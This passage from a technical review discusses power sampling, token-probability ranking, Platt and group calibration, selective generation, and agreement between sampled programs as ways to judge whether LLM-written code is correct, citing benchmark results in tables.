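2. The algorithm picks a random position in everything written so far, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest up to the end of the block.
3. It computes the acceptance probability for the new version.
4. It switches to the new version with that probability and otherwise keeps the old one. After ten such attempts, the model goes on to the next block.

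The acceptance probability is

min(1, [P(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [P(old)^α × q(new | old)])

where q(new | old) is the chance that a rewrite of the old version produces the new one. Z would appear both above and below the line, so it cancels. Suppose the old version has a probability of 0.012, the new one 0.010, and α is 4. The ratio of the powers is (0.010/0.012)⁴, or about 0.48. If rewriting produces either version equally often, the algorithm accepts the new one 48% of the time. If rewriting produces the new version only half as often as the old one, the ratio doubles to 0.96. This correction stops the result from depending on which versions happen to be easy to propose. With enough steps, the versions come up as often as the power distribution requires.

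The method uses no tests or extra training, but it writes a lot of text that it then discards. Karan and Du estimate that it produces almost nine times as many tokens as normal generation for a maths answer of average length.

On HumanEval, they compared it at α = 4 with ordinary sampling at temperatures of 1 and 0.25. The figures are the percentages of problems solved with one final answer.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling |
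|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |

The low temperature alone accounts for two thirds to three quarters of each total gain. It needs no extra computation, so the remaining 6 to 15 points are a fairer measure of power sampling. That is still more than ranking by mean log-probability usually gains. Power sampling also beat versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning, although that training used only maths problems and left Phi-3.5-mini solving 13.4% of HumanEval.

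These results show that small open models often give correct programs a high probability without producing them in ordinary sampling. But Karan and Du note that maximizing probability directly is not necessarily the right goal. On maths problems, α = 4 did better than the other values they tried.

### When sharpening helps and when it hurts

*Sharpen Without Search*, by Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which sharpening helps. The correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers together, so ordinary sampling usually fails. If A is the only correct program in the example above, squaring the probabilities raises the chance of success from 40% to 57%.

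If the three B programs are the correct ones, the same operation lowers the chance of success from 60% to 43%. This can happen whenever a model splits its probability among several ways of writing the same correct program.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, prove a general condition. Let C be the chance that a draw from the power distribution is correct. It equals the sum of P^α over the correct programs divided by the sum over all programs. The derivative of P^α with respect to α is P^α ln P, and working through the fraction gives

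dC/dα = C × (1 − C) × (L₁ − L₀)

L₁ is the average log-probability of the correct programs and L₀ is that of the incorrect ones, both averaged over draws from the power distribution. More sharpening increases C, the share of draws that are correct, exactly when L₁ is larger than L₀. The factor C × (1 − C) is largest when half the draws are correct and close to zero when nearly all are correct or nearly all are incorrect.

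L₁ and L₀ change with α, so sharpening can help at first and then do harm. In an invented example, a model writes one familiar but wrong program with probability 0.20, four correct programs with probability 0.10 each, and 40 odd, wrong programs with probability 0.01 each.

| Programs | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 2 | Share at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 familiar mistake | 20% | 48% | 80% |
| 4 correct programs | 40% | 48% | 20% |
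| 40 odd mistakes | 40% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Mild sharpening removes the unusual mistakes and raises the success rate. Stronger sharpening puts almost all the probability on the familiar mistake, because in the limit the result depends only on whether the most probable correct program is more probable than the most probable wrong one. The familiar mistake could easily be a widespread bug, or the Gregorian rule in a function for the Julian calendar. This fits the results for real bugs, where a high probability did not distinguish the bug from the fix.

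The best exponent therefore varies from problem to problem. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of the exponent, α, on 20 maths questions. One question had its best result at α = 16, while another already had perfect accuracy at α = 2. Their method adjusts α for each problem, raising it when the answers that many samples agree on also tend to be the more probable ones. On HumanEval, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.2% with fixed power sampling to 73.2%, and the scores of two maths-trained models by about 5 points each. The method also takes a vote over its samples at the end, so not all of this gain comes from the better exponent.

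*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), by Yang, Sun and Ma, examines what happens when a user draws several samples and combines them. Sharpening multiplies the relative weight of two samples by *e* raised to (α − 1) times the difference in their log-probabilities. With α = 4, a difference of 1 gives a factor of about 20, which shifts the weights moderately. A difference of 10 gives a factor of about ten trillion, so sharpening in effect picks the most probable sample and ignores the others.

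Yang and colleagues drew eight samples per problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, then weighted the samples either equally or by α = 4 before choosing a consensus answer. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that call many different libraries, the weighting helped two of the three models and hurt the third:

| Model | First sample | Consensus, equal weights | Consensus, power weights |
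|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 |

The effect was worse outside code. The power weights lowered the score in all six pairings of these models with a maths or physics benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. In one maths setting, the weight on correct answers rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the weight on the most popular wrong answer rose more and overtook it, so the consensus was wrong more often.

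The researchers also tried a gentler weighting that depends only on each sample's probability rank within its problem and levels off near the top. On BigCodeBench, it beat equal weights for all three models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. So probability still gave a little information about which sample was right after the samples had been compared with each other, but the power α = 4 often gave it too much weight.

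### How much simple selection achieves

The power distribution uses the probability of the whole sequence, so it should favor short text, as the summed log-probability does. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found this bias. They trained a model to match the power distribution directly instead of approximating it with a sampler, and came closer to the true distribution than earlier methods had. After this training, the base model Qwen2.5-7B gave answers that were far too short, and the researchers could not report a score for it.

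The samplers did not have this problem because they never reached their target. Competing versions of a block often differ by tens of units in log-probability, so when α is large, the algorithm rarely accepts a rewrite that is less probable than the old version. Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling works in practice as a search for probable text, which suggests a simpler search might do as well.

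They tested this on maths and science questions. The figures below are the percentages of problems the base model answered correctly on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Power-SMC is a faster successor to Karan and Du's sampler.

| Method | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| One sample at temperature 1 | 39.0 |
| One sample at temperature 0.25 | 63.1 |
| Best of 16 by summed log-probability | 62.6 |
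| Best of 16 by mean log-probability | 67.2 |
| Best of 16, pruned during writing | 70.0 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 |

The pruned version generates 16 samples in parallel. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable beginnings and copies them to fill the 16 places again. It scored within a point of Power-SMC. Choosing by the mean recovered over half of Power-SMC's advantage over a low temperature, while choosing by the sum recovered none of it. The same contrast between sum and mean appeared with Codex five years earlier, on a different kind of task.

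Training a model to match the power distribution did work for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had already learned to write answers of a sensible length. It scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% from sampling at a low temperature. The weaker Phi-3.5-mini gained only 1.9 points from the same training. Talwar and colleagues therefore argue that accurate sharpening helps only when the model is already reasonably good at the task. They did not test code, where the length bias could be milder or worse depending on how much a complete solution has to contain.

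Even a model that is good at the task may gain little from power sampling. Xiao and colleagues applied fixed power sampling to DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and its HumanEval score rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had already done much of the same sharpening.

The evidence on simple selection for code is less consistent. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports HumanEval results for a best-of-32 baseline alongside the power samplers. For Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-32 reached 60.9%, close to power sampling's 62.2%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 51.2%, the same as a single sample at a low temperature, while power sampling reached 57.3%.

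HumanEval is also too small to reliably detect differences of a few points. At a pass rate of 60%, its 164 problems give a standard error of almost 4 points. Xiao and colleagues list 76.1% for Power-SMC with Qwen2.5-7B, while Guo and colleagues list 68.3% for the same sampler and model.

Guo and colleagues mainly made power sampling faster. They measured the model's uncertainty at each token and found that it was concentrated in a few places. More than half of the blocks in HumanEval answers contained no highly uncertain token. Their sampler skips those blocks and starts its rewrites just before the uncertain tokens. In its quickest form, it ran about 9 to 13 times as fast as standard power sampling on HumanEval. Its accuracy was about the same over eight repeated runs, so most of the rewriting in the original method had been wasted on code that the model would have written the same way again.

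Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues remove most of the extra computation by training the model on its own sharpened answers, so that it needs only one attempt per question. They trained almost entirely on maths and used no reference answers, yet scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval rose by up to 5.3 points.

### One problem or many

All of these rankings compare versions of a program written for the same prompt. The versions share much of their code, so differences in probability come mostly from the choices that distinguish them. Choosing the version with the highest mean log-probability usually gives a working program somewhat more often than choosing at random. The gain is often only a few percentage points, and on some combinations of model and benchmark there is no gain, or the results are worse than random choice.

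Ranking versions by probability always puts one first, even if all of them are wrong. In the Codex-S experiment, none of the 100 samples passed for 22.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability still returned a program for each one. To decide whether to use the top-ranked version, a user has to compare its score with scores from other problems, and those also depend on things unrelated to correctness, such as the programming language and the amount of boilerplate.

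A score can be good at separating correct programs from incorrect ones across different problems but useless for choosing among programs for the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and ten for a hard one. Nine of the easy problem's programs work, and one of the hard problem's does. Every program for the easy problem has a mean log-probability of −0.1, and every program for the hard problem has −0.5. Pairing each correct program with each incorrect one gives 100 pairs. The correct program has the higher score in 81 pairs, the lower score in 1, and the same score in the other 18, which are the pairs from the same problem. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90.

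That looks excellent, and the user can tell from the score to be more careful with the hard problem. But within each problem all ten programs have the same score, so it doesn't help the user find the one that works. Conversely, a score can rank the working program first on every problem but vary so much between problems that no single cutoff separates good code from bad. A correlation or AUROC computed over many problems at once mixes ranking within a problem with comparison across problems, and a high figure may mostly reflect higher scores on easy problems than on hard ones.

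## How closely does a model's confidence match the share of its code that works?

A user who sees only one completion can't rank it against others, so its confidence helps only if the same value corresponds to about the same chance of being correct on different problems. Spiess and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, Codex and the open model CodeGen2-16B on three kinds of task. For line completion, the models filled in missing lines in 1,988 functions from 50 popular Python projects. For function synthesis, the models wrote the short functions of HumanEval and MBPP. For repair, they rewrote single buggy lines of Java, 120 from Defects4J and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J. ManySStuBs4J has no tests, so a repair there counted as correct only if its text matched the programmer's fix.

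The researchers computed one confidence score by averaging the token probabilities and another by multiplying them, which gives the sequence probability. They also had the models judge their own code, either with a "True" or "False" answer or with a written percentage.

### High averages and failing tests

The buggy line for clearing scheduled jobs, with its average token probability of 91%, is an example. GPT-3.5 had to complete a method that began

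`def clear(self, tag: Optional[Hashable] = None) -> None:`

It wrote

`self.jobs[:] = [job for job in self.jobs if job.tag != tag]`

The line is ordinary Python for removing the jobs with a certain tag. One visible problem occurs when the caller omits the optional tag. `tag` is then `None`, and the line keeps every job that has a tag, although a method called `clear` should presumably remove them all.

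Only 52% of the line completions with an average above 90% passed the tests. About a third of all the lines passed, so lines with a high average were more likely to pass, but much less likely than their average indicated. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's two scores were from its results.

| Task | Share correct | Average: ECE | Average: skill | Product: ECE | Product: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
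| Line completion | 33% | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| HumanEval | 65% | 0.23 | −0.18 | 0.63 | −1.70 |
| MBPP | 72% | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.71 | −2.50 |
| Defects4J repair | 19% | 0.73 | −3.39 | 0.28 | −0.63 |
| ManySStuBs4J repair | 20% | 0.69 | −2.94 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Every skill score in the table is negative, so a user would have done better to assign every completion the same confidence, equal to the share in the second column. Across all the models, the ECE of these two scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. The best skill score for any unadjusted measure, about 0.05, came from a True/False self-check on the 120 Defects4J bugs, which are too few to rule out luck.

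The average of the token probabilities tends to overstate how often code works, while their product tends to understate it. On line completion, the average was roughly 79%, but only 33% of lines passed. Because the product shrinks with length, GPT-3.5's sequence probabilities on HumanEval averaged only about 2%, although 65% of the functions passed.

The scores were more useful for ranking outputs than as estimates of the probability that the code was correct. On line completion, both scores had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 for all three models. On whole functions, AUROC ranged from 0.44 for CodeGen2's sequence probability on HumanEval, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.77 for GPT-3.5's. On repair, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.66.

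### From one token to a whole line

These same models are well calibrated on single tokens. When Codex gave a token a probability of 0.9, that token was the next one in the file about 90% of the time. But "correct" here means only that the token is the one the programmer wrote.

If a line has ten tokens and each has a 0.9 chance of matching the original, the chance that the whole line matches is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The product of the token probabilities therefore estimates the chance of an exact match, while their average, still 0.9, isn't the probability of any outcome for the whole line. Spiess and colleagues found that unadjusted scores were well calibrated only for exact matches in line completion.

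The probability that a model writes a particular version of a line is different from the probability that the line it writes passes the tests. If three working versions of a line each have a sequence probability of 0.3, the model writes a working line 90% of the time. For another line, a common bug could have a probability of 0.9. Even perfect token probabilities would therefore not be enough to determine how likely a line is to work.

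Spiess and colleagues say that about half of the GPT-3.5 lines that passed the tests did not match the original text, but their pass and match rates imply only a third.

### Correcting confidence with known results

Platt scaling adjusts a score with the help of completions whose results are already known. It converts the raw score p into a new confidence with a curve that has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

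corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln p + b))

Logistic regression, a standard method, finds the a and b that best fit the known results. With a = 5 and b = 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.56, 0.80 becomes 0.35 and 0.60 becomes 0.11. The correction keeps the scores in the same order as long as a is positive, so it can make the percentages more accurate without improving the ranking.

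Spiess and colleagues fitted the curve on four fifths of each dataset, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every completion had a corrected score. The average ECE over all models, tasks and measures fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

Much of that improvement came from bucket collapse, which makes the ECE look good by giving every completion nearly the same confidence. Platt scaling does this when the raw score is unrelated to the results, because the best a is then close to zero. For example, with a = 0 and b = −0.71, every line gets a confidence of 0.33, which is GPT-3.5's pass rate on line completion.

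The skill scores after scaling show how much information the average and the product held about whether the code was correct. On line completion, both had skill scores of 0.07 to 0.09 for all three models, somewhat above the 0.05 that the German weather service treats as a minimum. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5's product reached 0.15, while its average stayed slightly below zero. Codex's two scores were 0.11 and 0.14, and CodeGen2 had almost no skill. On repair, neither measure had a skill score above 0.05 for any model.

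The same token-probability scores were only weak predictors of whether a completed line worked, but much better predictors of whether it exactly matched what the programmer wrote. When only exact matches counted as correct, their skill after scaling was between 0.30 and 0.43.

Examples from similar code helped more. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 five earlier line completions and their test results, then asked it whether a new completion was correct. The skill score after scaling was zero with randomly chosen examples and 0.15 with examples from similar code, which was the best result for line completion.

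Platt scaling also needs enough known results from the right kind of task. Reaching a positive skill score could take more than 64 completions, and more data kept helping into the hundreds. When the researchers fitted the curve for GPT-3.5's sequence probability on line completion and used it on whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. This is unsurprising because a sequence probability of 0.001 is very low for one line but normal for a function. Moving a curve between HumanEval and MBPP worked much better, lowering the skill score for a True/False self-check only from 0.14 to 0.12.

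### The least likely token

These scores may be less reliable for code repair because a repaired line is mostly a copy of the old one. The copied tokens have probabilities close to 1, which hide any uncertainty about the few new tokens. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* tests this idea with 14 open models on fixing bugs, fixing security weaknesses and revising code in response to a reviewer's comment.

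After Platt scaling, the average token probabilities on the bug fixes all fell into a single bin out of ten for 5 of the 14 models. On the security fixes, this happened for 8 or 11 models, depending on the standard of correctness. The lowest single token probability worked better. On the bug fixes, its scaled values covered five to nine bins, and its Brier score was the lowest or tied for lowest for every model.

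Someone who wants to see only the more reliable fixes needs confidence scores that separate them from the rest. CodeLlama-70B's bug fixes matched the programmer's text 40.5% of the time. The corrected confidence from sequence-level scores, such as the average, never rose above 0.44, which is only slightly higher than that overall rate. Scores based on the least likely tokens, combined with a more flexible form of scaling, reached 0.73, and the share of correct fixes above each cutoff still roughly matched the confidence.

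The researchers judged these revisions without running tests. They counted a revision as correct if it matched the reference text, or if it was closer to that text than the original code was. For security fixes, they also used a scanner that looks for known weaknesses and accepts fixes worded differently from the reference. The scanner's results were harder to predict. The rank correlation between the lowest token probability and correctness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.08 to 0.31 for getting closer to the reference text and 0.00 to 0.18 for passing the scanner. This resembles the gap between exact matches and passing tests in line completion.

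An unlikely token is often harmless. When a model names a new variable, it has many good choices, so each gets a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting unlikely tokens helps programmers. Thirty programmers received flawed Codex solutions to short Python tasks, such as writing a number in base 7. They saw the code with no highlights, with highlights on the least probable tokens, or with highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit.

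To find the last group of tokens, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same solutions beforehand, six per task. If three of the six changed a token, its edit probability was 50%. One solution contained `1` where it needed `-1`. The edit highlights marked that part of the code, while the probability highlights marked the function's name, which was correct.

Programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes with the edit highlights. Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over code without highlights. But the edit highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code with the help of tests. The experiment shows how much a good signal would help, but not whether software could produce one for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of how programmers edit generated code.

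### Different corrections for different code

A single Platt curve can be accurate on average even if it is wrong for every kind of code. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) compares a request for bubble sort, a simple sorting method, with one for fully homomorphic encryption, an advanced way to compute on encrypted data. One curve may give too little confidence to code for the first and too much to code for the second. Multicalibration requires confidence to match the share of programs that work within each group as well as overall. The groups can overlap, since a program can be both long and written in Rust.

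Campos and colleagues group programs by language, length and complexity. One of their best methods finds the group and range of confidence with the largest error, refits the confidence there, and repeats this until results on separate validation data stop improving. They tested it on about 171,000 programs from three open models: Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The raw confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the output, including any reasoning before the code. The table gives skill scores on three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains recent competition problems in Python, and MultiPL-E and McEval cover many languages.

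| Model and benchmark | Raw | Platt scaling | Scaling by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder, MultiPL-E | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-Coder, McEval | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS, LiveCodeBench | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS, MultiPL-E | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS, McEval | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| R1 distilled, MultiPL-E | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
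| R1 distilled, McEval | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

The raw percentages of these newer models were again worse than the base rate. Scaling by group beat ordinary Platt scaling in every comparison. The gain was especially large for Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs in McEval, where the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 50 percentage points after Platt scaling and about 19 after scaling by group.

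Some of this gain may come from differences in pass rates between programming languages rather than from token probabilities. Suppose a test set is half Python and half Rust, and 80% of the Python programs pass but only 20% of the Rust ones. Predicting the overall pass rate of 50% for every program gives a Brier score of 0.25. Predicting 80% for all Python programs and 20% for all Rust programs gives a Brier score of 0.16 and a skill score of 0.36, without looking at any of the code. The paper's main comparison doesn't include a forecast of this kind. Language was the most useful single way of grouping McEval programs, which fits this explanation.

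The 0.76 for GPT-OSS is also less impressive than it looks, because that model's failures on LiveCodeBench were mostly cases where it produced no usable code, which can be detected without a confidence score. About 91% of the programs it did produce were correct. Qwen3-Coder's results are more informative. With the cases of missing code excluded, a simple rescaling that ignores groups had a skill score of 0.28 on LiveCodeBench, down from 0.38, while scaling by group had 0.42.

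*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* uses a related method that automatically finds groups of similar code and fits a curve to each. The method helped most when models revised code in response to reviewers' comments, which can ask for almost anything. For CodeLlama-70B's exact matches, the ECE of the lowest token probability fell from 0.21 to 0.10. The improvement was small on bug fixes, which dealt with a fixed set of rules. The researchers picked the settings that worked best on the test data, so the figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is.

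### Confidence in the editor

Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, examined confidence in everyday use. They analysed 24.8 million suggestions that a small model, JetBrains' Mellum-4b, made in IDEs, the editors in which programmers write and run code. The suggestions came from about 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025. Users accepted 26% of the suggestions.

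The researchers fitted a Platt curve on about 20,000 separate code samples and applied it to the editor records. The ECE fell from 0.301 to 0.092, and the skill score rose from −0.558 to −0.015. The curve removed most of the overconfidence, but a constant forecast of 26% would still have been slightly better. Separate curves for Java, Python and Kotlin gave no consistent improvement. The remaining error may partly be another failure of transfer, because the curve was fitted to predict how closely a suggestion matches existing code, which is not quite the outcome in the editor records.

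A curve that kept adapting to each user's choices had an average skill score of 0.020, with 0.024 for the most active users and 0.009 for the least active. Scores varied widely between users, with a standard deviation of 0.107, so many users probably had negative scores. Adapting the curve to each project as well made the results worse where there was little data.

These figures measure whether developers accept a suggestion, not whether it works. A developer may reject correct code after thinking of another solution, or accept wrong code and fix it later. The weak results therefore leave open whether probability predicts correctness in real projects. But they show that it is a poor guide to which suggestions developers will accept, even though editors commonly use it to choose what to show.

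Koohestani and colleagues also asked 153 professional developers about two designs that show confidence with colours instead of numbers. Both designs received a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. About half the developers preferred coloured lines in a panel of generated code, over a third preferred a signal next to the autocompletion, and 17 rejected both.

### Withholding uncertain code

A system can also use confidence to decide whether to show any code at all. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, show a program only if its mean log-probability reaches a cutoff. The user chooses a maximum error rate, say 30%. The method then uses problems with known solutions to find the lowest cutoff that keeps the error rate among the programs shown below that maximum, with a margin for the limited number of problems and for mistakes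 in judging the programs. With the usual settings, the error rate on new problems stays within the maximum with at least 90% probability, provided they come from the same source as the known ones.

The researchers created hundreds of tests per problem by fuzzing, which means running the reference solution on many automatically varied inputs and recording the outputs. They leniently counted a program as correct if it would pass at least about 65% of such tests.

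On APPS, a set of programming problems of varying difficulty, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 43% to 22%, but the system answered only 34% of the problems. Out of 100 problems, GPT-4o alone gets about 57 right and 43 wrong. With the cutoff, a user sees about 26 right programs and 8 wrong ones. The system withholds the other 31 right programs and 35 wrong ones, so nearly half of the programs it withholds are right.

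On MBPP, GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, below the chosen limit of 40%, so the system showed almost all of the model's programs. The method couldn't meet a 30% limit with CodeLlama-13B because that model's probabilities didn't separate good programs from bad ones well enough. When the method can't meet a limit, it returns the lowest one it can guarantee. It also failed to keep GPT-4o's errors within a stricter limit when the score was a confidence figure written by the model itself.

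## Does agreement between several versions show which code is right?

A token-probability score applies to one program text, but many texts can produce the same behaviour. Programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs form a behaviour class, even if their code differs. The model's probability for a behaviour is the sum of its probabilities for all the texts in that class.

Take a task that needs the Julian leap-year rule. `return year % 4 == 0` and `return not year % 4` always give the same answer, and so do longer versions with an `if` statement or an extra variable. In this invented example, the model spreads its probability over 22 texts:

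| Behaviour | Number of texts | Probability of each text | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian rule (correct) | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Gregorian rule (wrong) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Other mistakes, all different | 15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The most probable text is the Gregorian line, which is wrong, and power sampling with α = 4 would produce it 87% of the time. The most probable behaviour is Julian, which is correct. If a user draws ten ordinary samples and groups them by behaviour, the Julian group is larger than the Gregorian one about 86% of the time.

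### Measuring agreement

The usual way to group programs is to run them. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) puts two programs in the same class if they produce identical outputs on the same test inputs. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, so software can generate the inputs.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs agree on every input, so the classes depend on which inputs the software tries. The Julian and Gregorian rules rarely differ, so they end up in the same class 93% of the time when the software tries ten random years, but almost never when it tries 1,000.

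If n_c of the n programs fall into class c, its share is p(c) = n_c / n. The simplest measure of agreement is the largest share. Entropy uses all of the classes:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Bouchard and colleagues use a measure called functional entropy, H, which is zero when all n programs behave the same and reaches its maximum, ln n, when they all behave differently. They turn it into a confidence between 0 and 1 by computing 1 − H / ln n. They also use the functional equivalence rate, the share of the extra samples that behave like the program the user will see.

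For example, a model writes one program to show the user and ten more for comparison, and the 11 programs form classes of 7, 3 and 1. The entropy is 0.86, which gives a confidence of 0.64. If the user's program is in the class of 7, six of the ten others match it, so its equivalence rate is 0.6. If it is in the class of 3, two match it and the rate is 0.2. The entropy is the same in both cases because it measures how much the model's programs vary on the task and doesn't depend on which one the user sees.

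Neither measure accounts for how much the classes differ. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares two tasks, each with ten samples that split eight to two between classes. Both tasks have an entropy of 0.50, but they differ in correctness. The paper therefore also measures the distance between the classes' behaviours.

### What disagreement proves

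If each input has only one correct output, and two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of the programs is wrong. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. Let A and B be two programs that a model writes independently for the same task, X a random input and f the correct function. The error rate E is the chance that a program's output on X differs from f(X). The incoherence I is the chance that A and B give different outputs on X.

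Whenever A(X) ≠ B(X), either A(X) ≠ f(X) or B(X) ≠ f(X), or both. The chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

I ≤ P(A(X) ≠ f(X)) + P(B(X) ≠ f(X)) = 2E

The error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. The same argument works for whole behaviours as well as single outputs. In the leap-year example, two samples behave the same with probability 0.60² + 0.25² + 15 × 0.01² = 0.424, so they differ with probability 0.576. This means the model must be wrong at least 28.8% of the time, and its actual error rate is 40%.

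The bound gives no upper limit on errors. If all the programs agree, it only says that the error rate is at least zero.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and 426 MBPP tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers compared on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' test inputs. Among tasks where any of the programs made errors, the programs disagreed on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. The researchers describe this as identifying about two thirds of incorrect programs, but these are percentages of tasks. When the programs disagree, at least one of the ten is wrong, but the one the user sees may still be right.

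On tasks where all the programs agreed, the average error rate was 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks. Some of the remaining errors may come from vague task descriptions, where the programs all follow one reasonable reading and the reference solution follows another.

The averages hide large differences between models. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, a longer version of the paper, list each model's results. These are four of them on HumanEval:

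| Model | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Faulty tasks detected | Error rate without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 70% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 30% | 6.0% |

Agreement was a very good sign that Llama's programs were correct, but it was almost no evidence that Claude's were. Claude made few errors, but it usually made the same one in all ten programs, so half its disagreement rate was only about a twentieth of its error rate. DeepSeek-R1 made nearly as few errors, and its programs still disagreed often enough to reveal most of them. Agreement is therefore not necessarily less informative for a more accurate model.

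The proof also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where this is false. A program has to replace each question mark in a string with a letter so that the result contains the letters of a target string in order. For the string `??` and the target `a`, both `aa` and `ab` are valid. Two correct programs can therefore disagree, and the correct programs can split into many small classes while programs that share a common mistake form the largest one.

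### Agreement compared with token probability

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the two signals directly. They drew five programs per problem from GPT-3.5 and CodeGen-6B on LiveCodeBench. They grouped the programs using symbolic execution, which runs programs on symbols instead of specific values and searches for an input that makes two programs behave differently. They put two programs in the same class if the search found no such input within ten seconds.

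They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the share of tests that the top-ranked program passed. On the easy problems, the correlations were:

| Score | GPT-3.5 | CodeGen-6B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, samples weighted by probability | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Entropy, all samples weighted equally | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Probability of the top-ranked program | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The entropy correlations are negative because more disagreement goes with fewer passed tests. GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.17 was weak but statistically significant. On medium and hard problems, it fell to 0.11 and 0.09, neither of them significant. Sharma and David conclude that log-probability has no meaningful correlation with correctness. That conclusion is too broad, because it rests on two old models and because GPT-3.5's sequence probability ranked HumanEval solutions fairly well in tests by Spiess and colleagues.

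The entropy formula they print is also unusual because it adds up −log p(c) without multiplying each term by p(c). In one of their examples, three programs form three classes with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Their formula gives about 7.4, which indicates high uncertainty, while the standard formula gives almost zero. Their score mostly rises with the number of different behaviours, even very improbable ones. This may be why it worked about as well when they ignored the model's probabilities and weighted all samples equally.

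Bouchard and colleagues tested more recent models on a larger scale. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5 on 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL, the language for querying databases. For each problem, each model wrote one program by greedy decoding and ten more at a temperature of 1. To group the programs, the researchers asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether two programs were equivalent, rather than running them.

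Each model also evaluated its own code in two ways. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether its code is correct, and verbalized confidence is a rating the model writes out. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
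| Lowest token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

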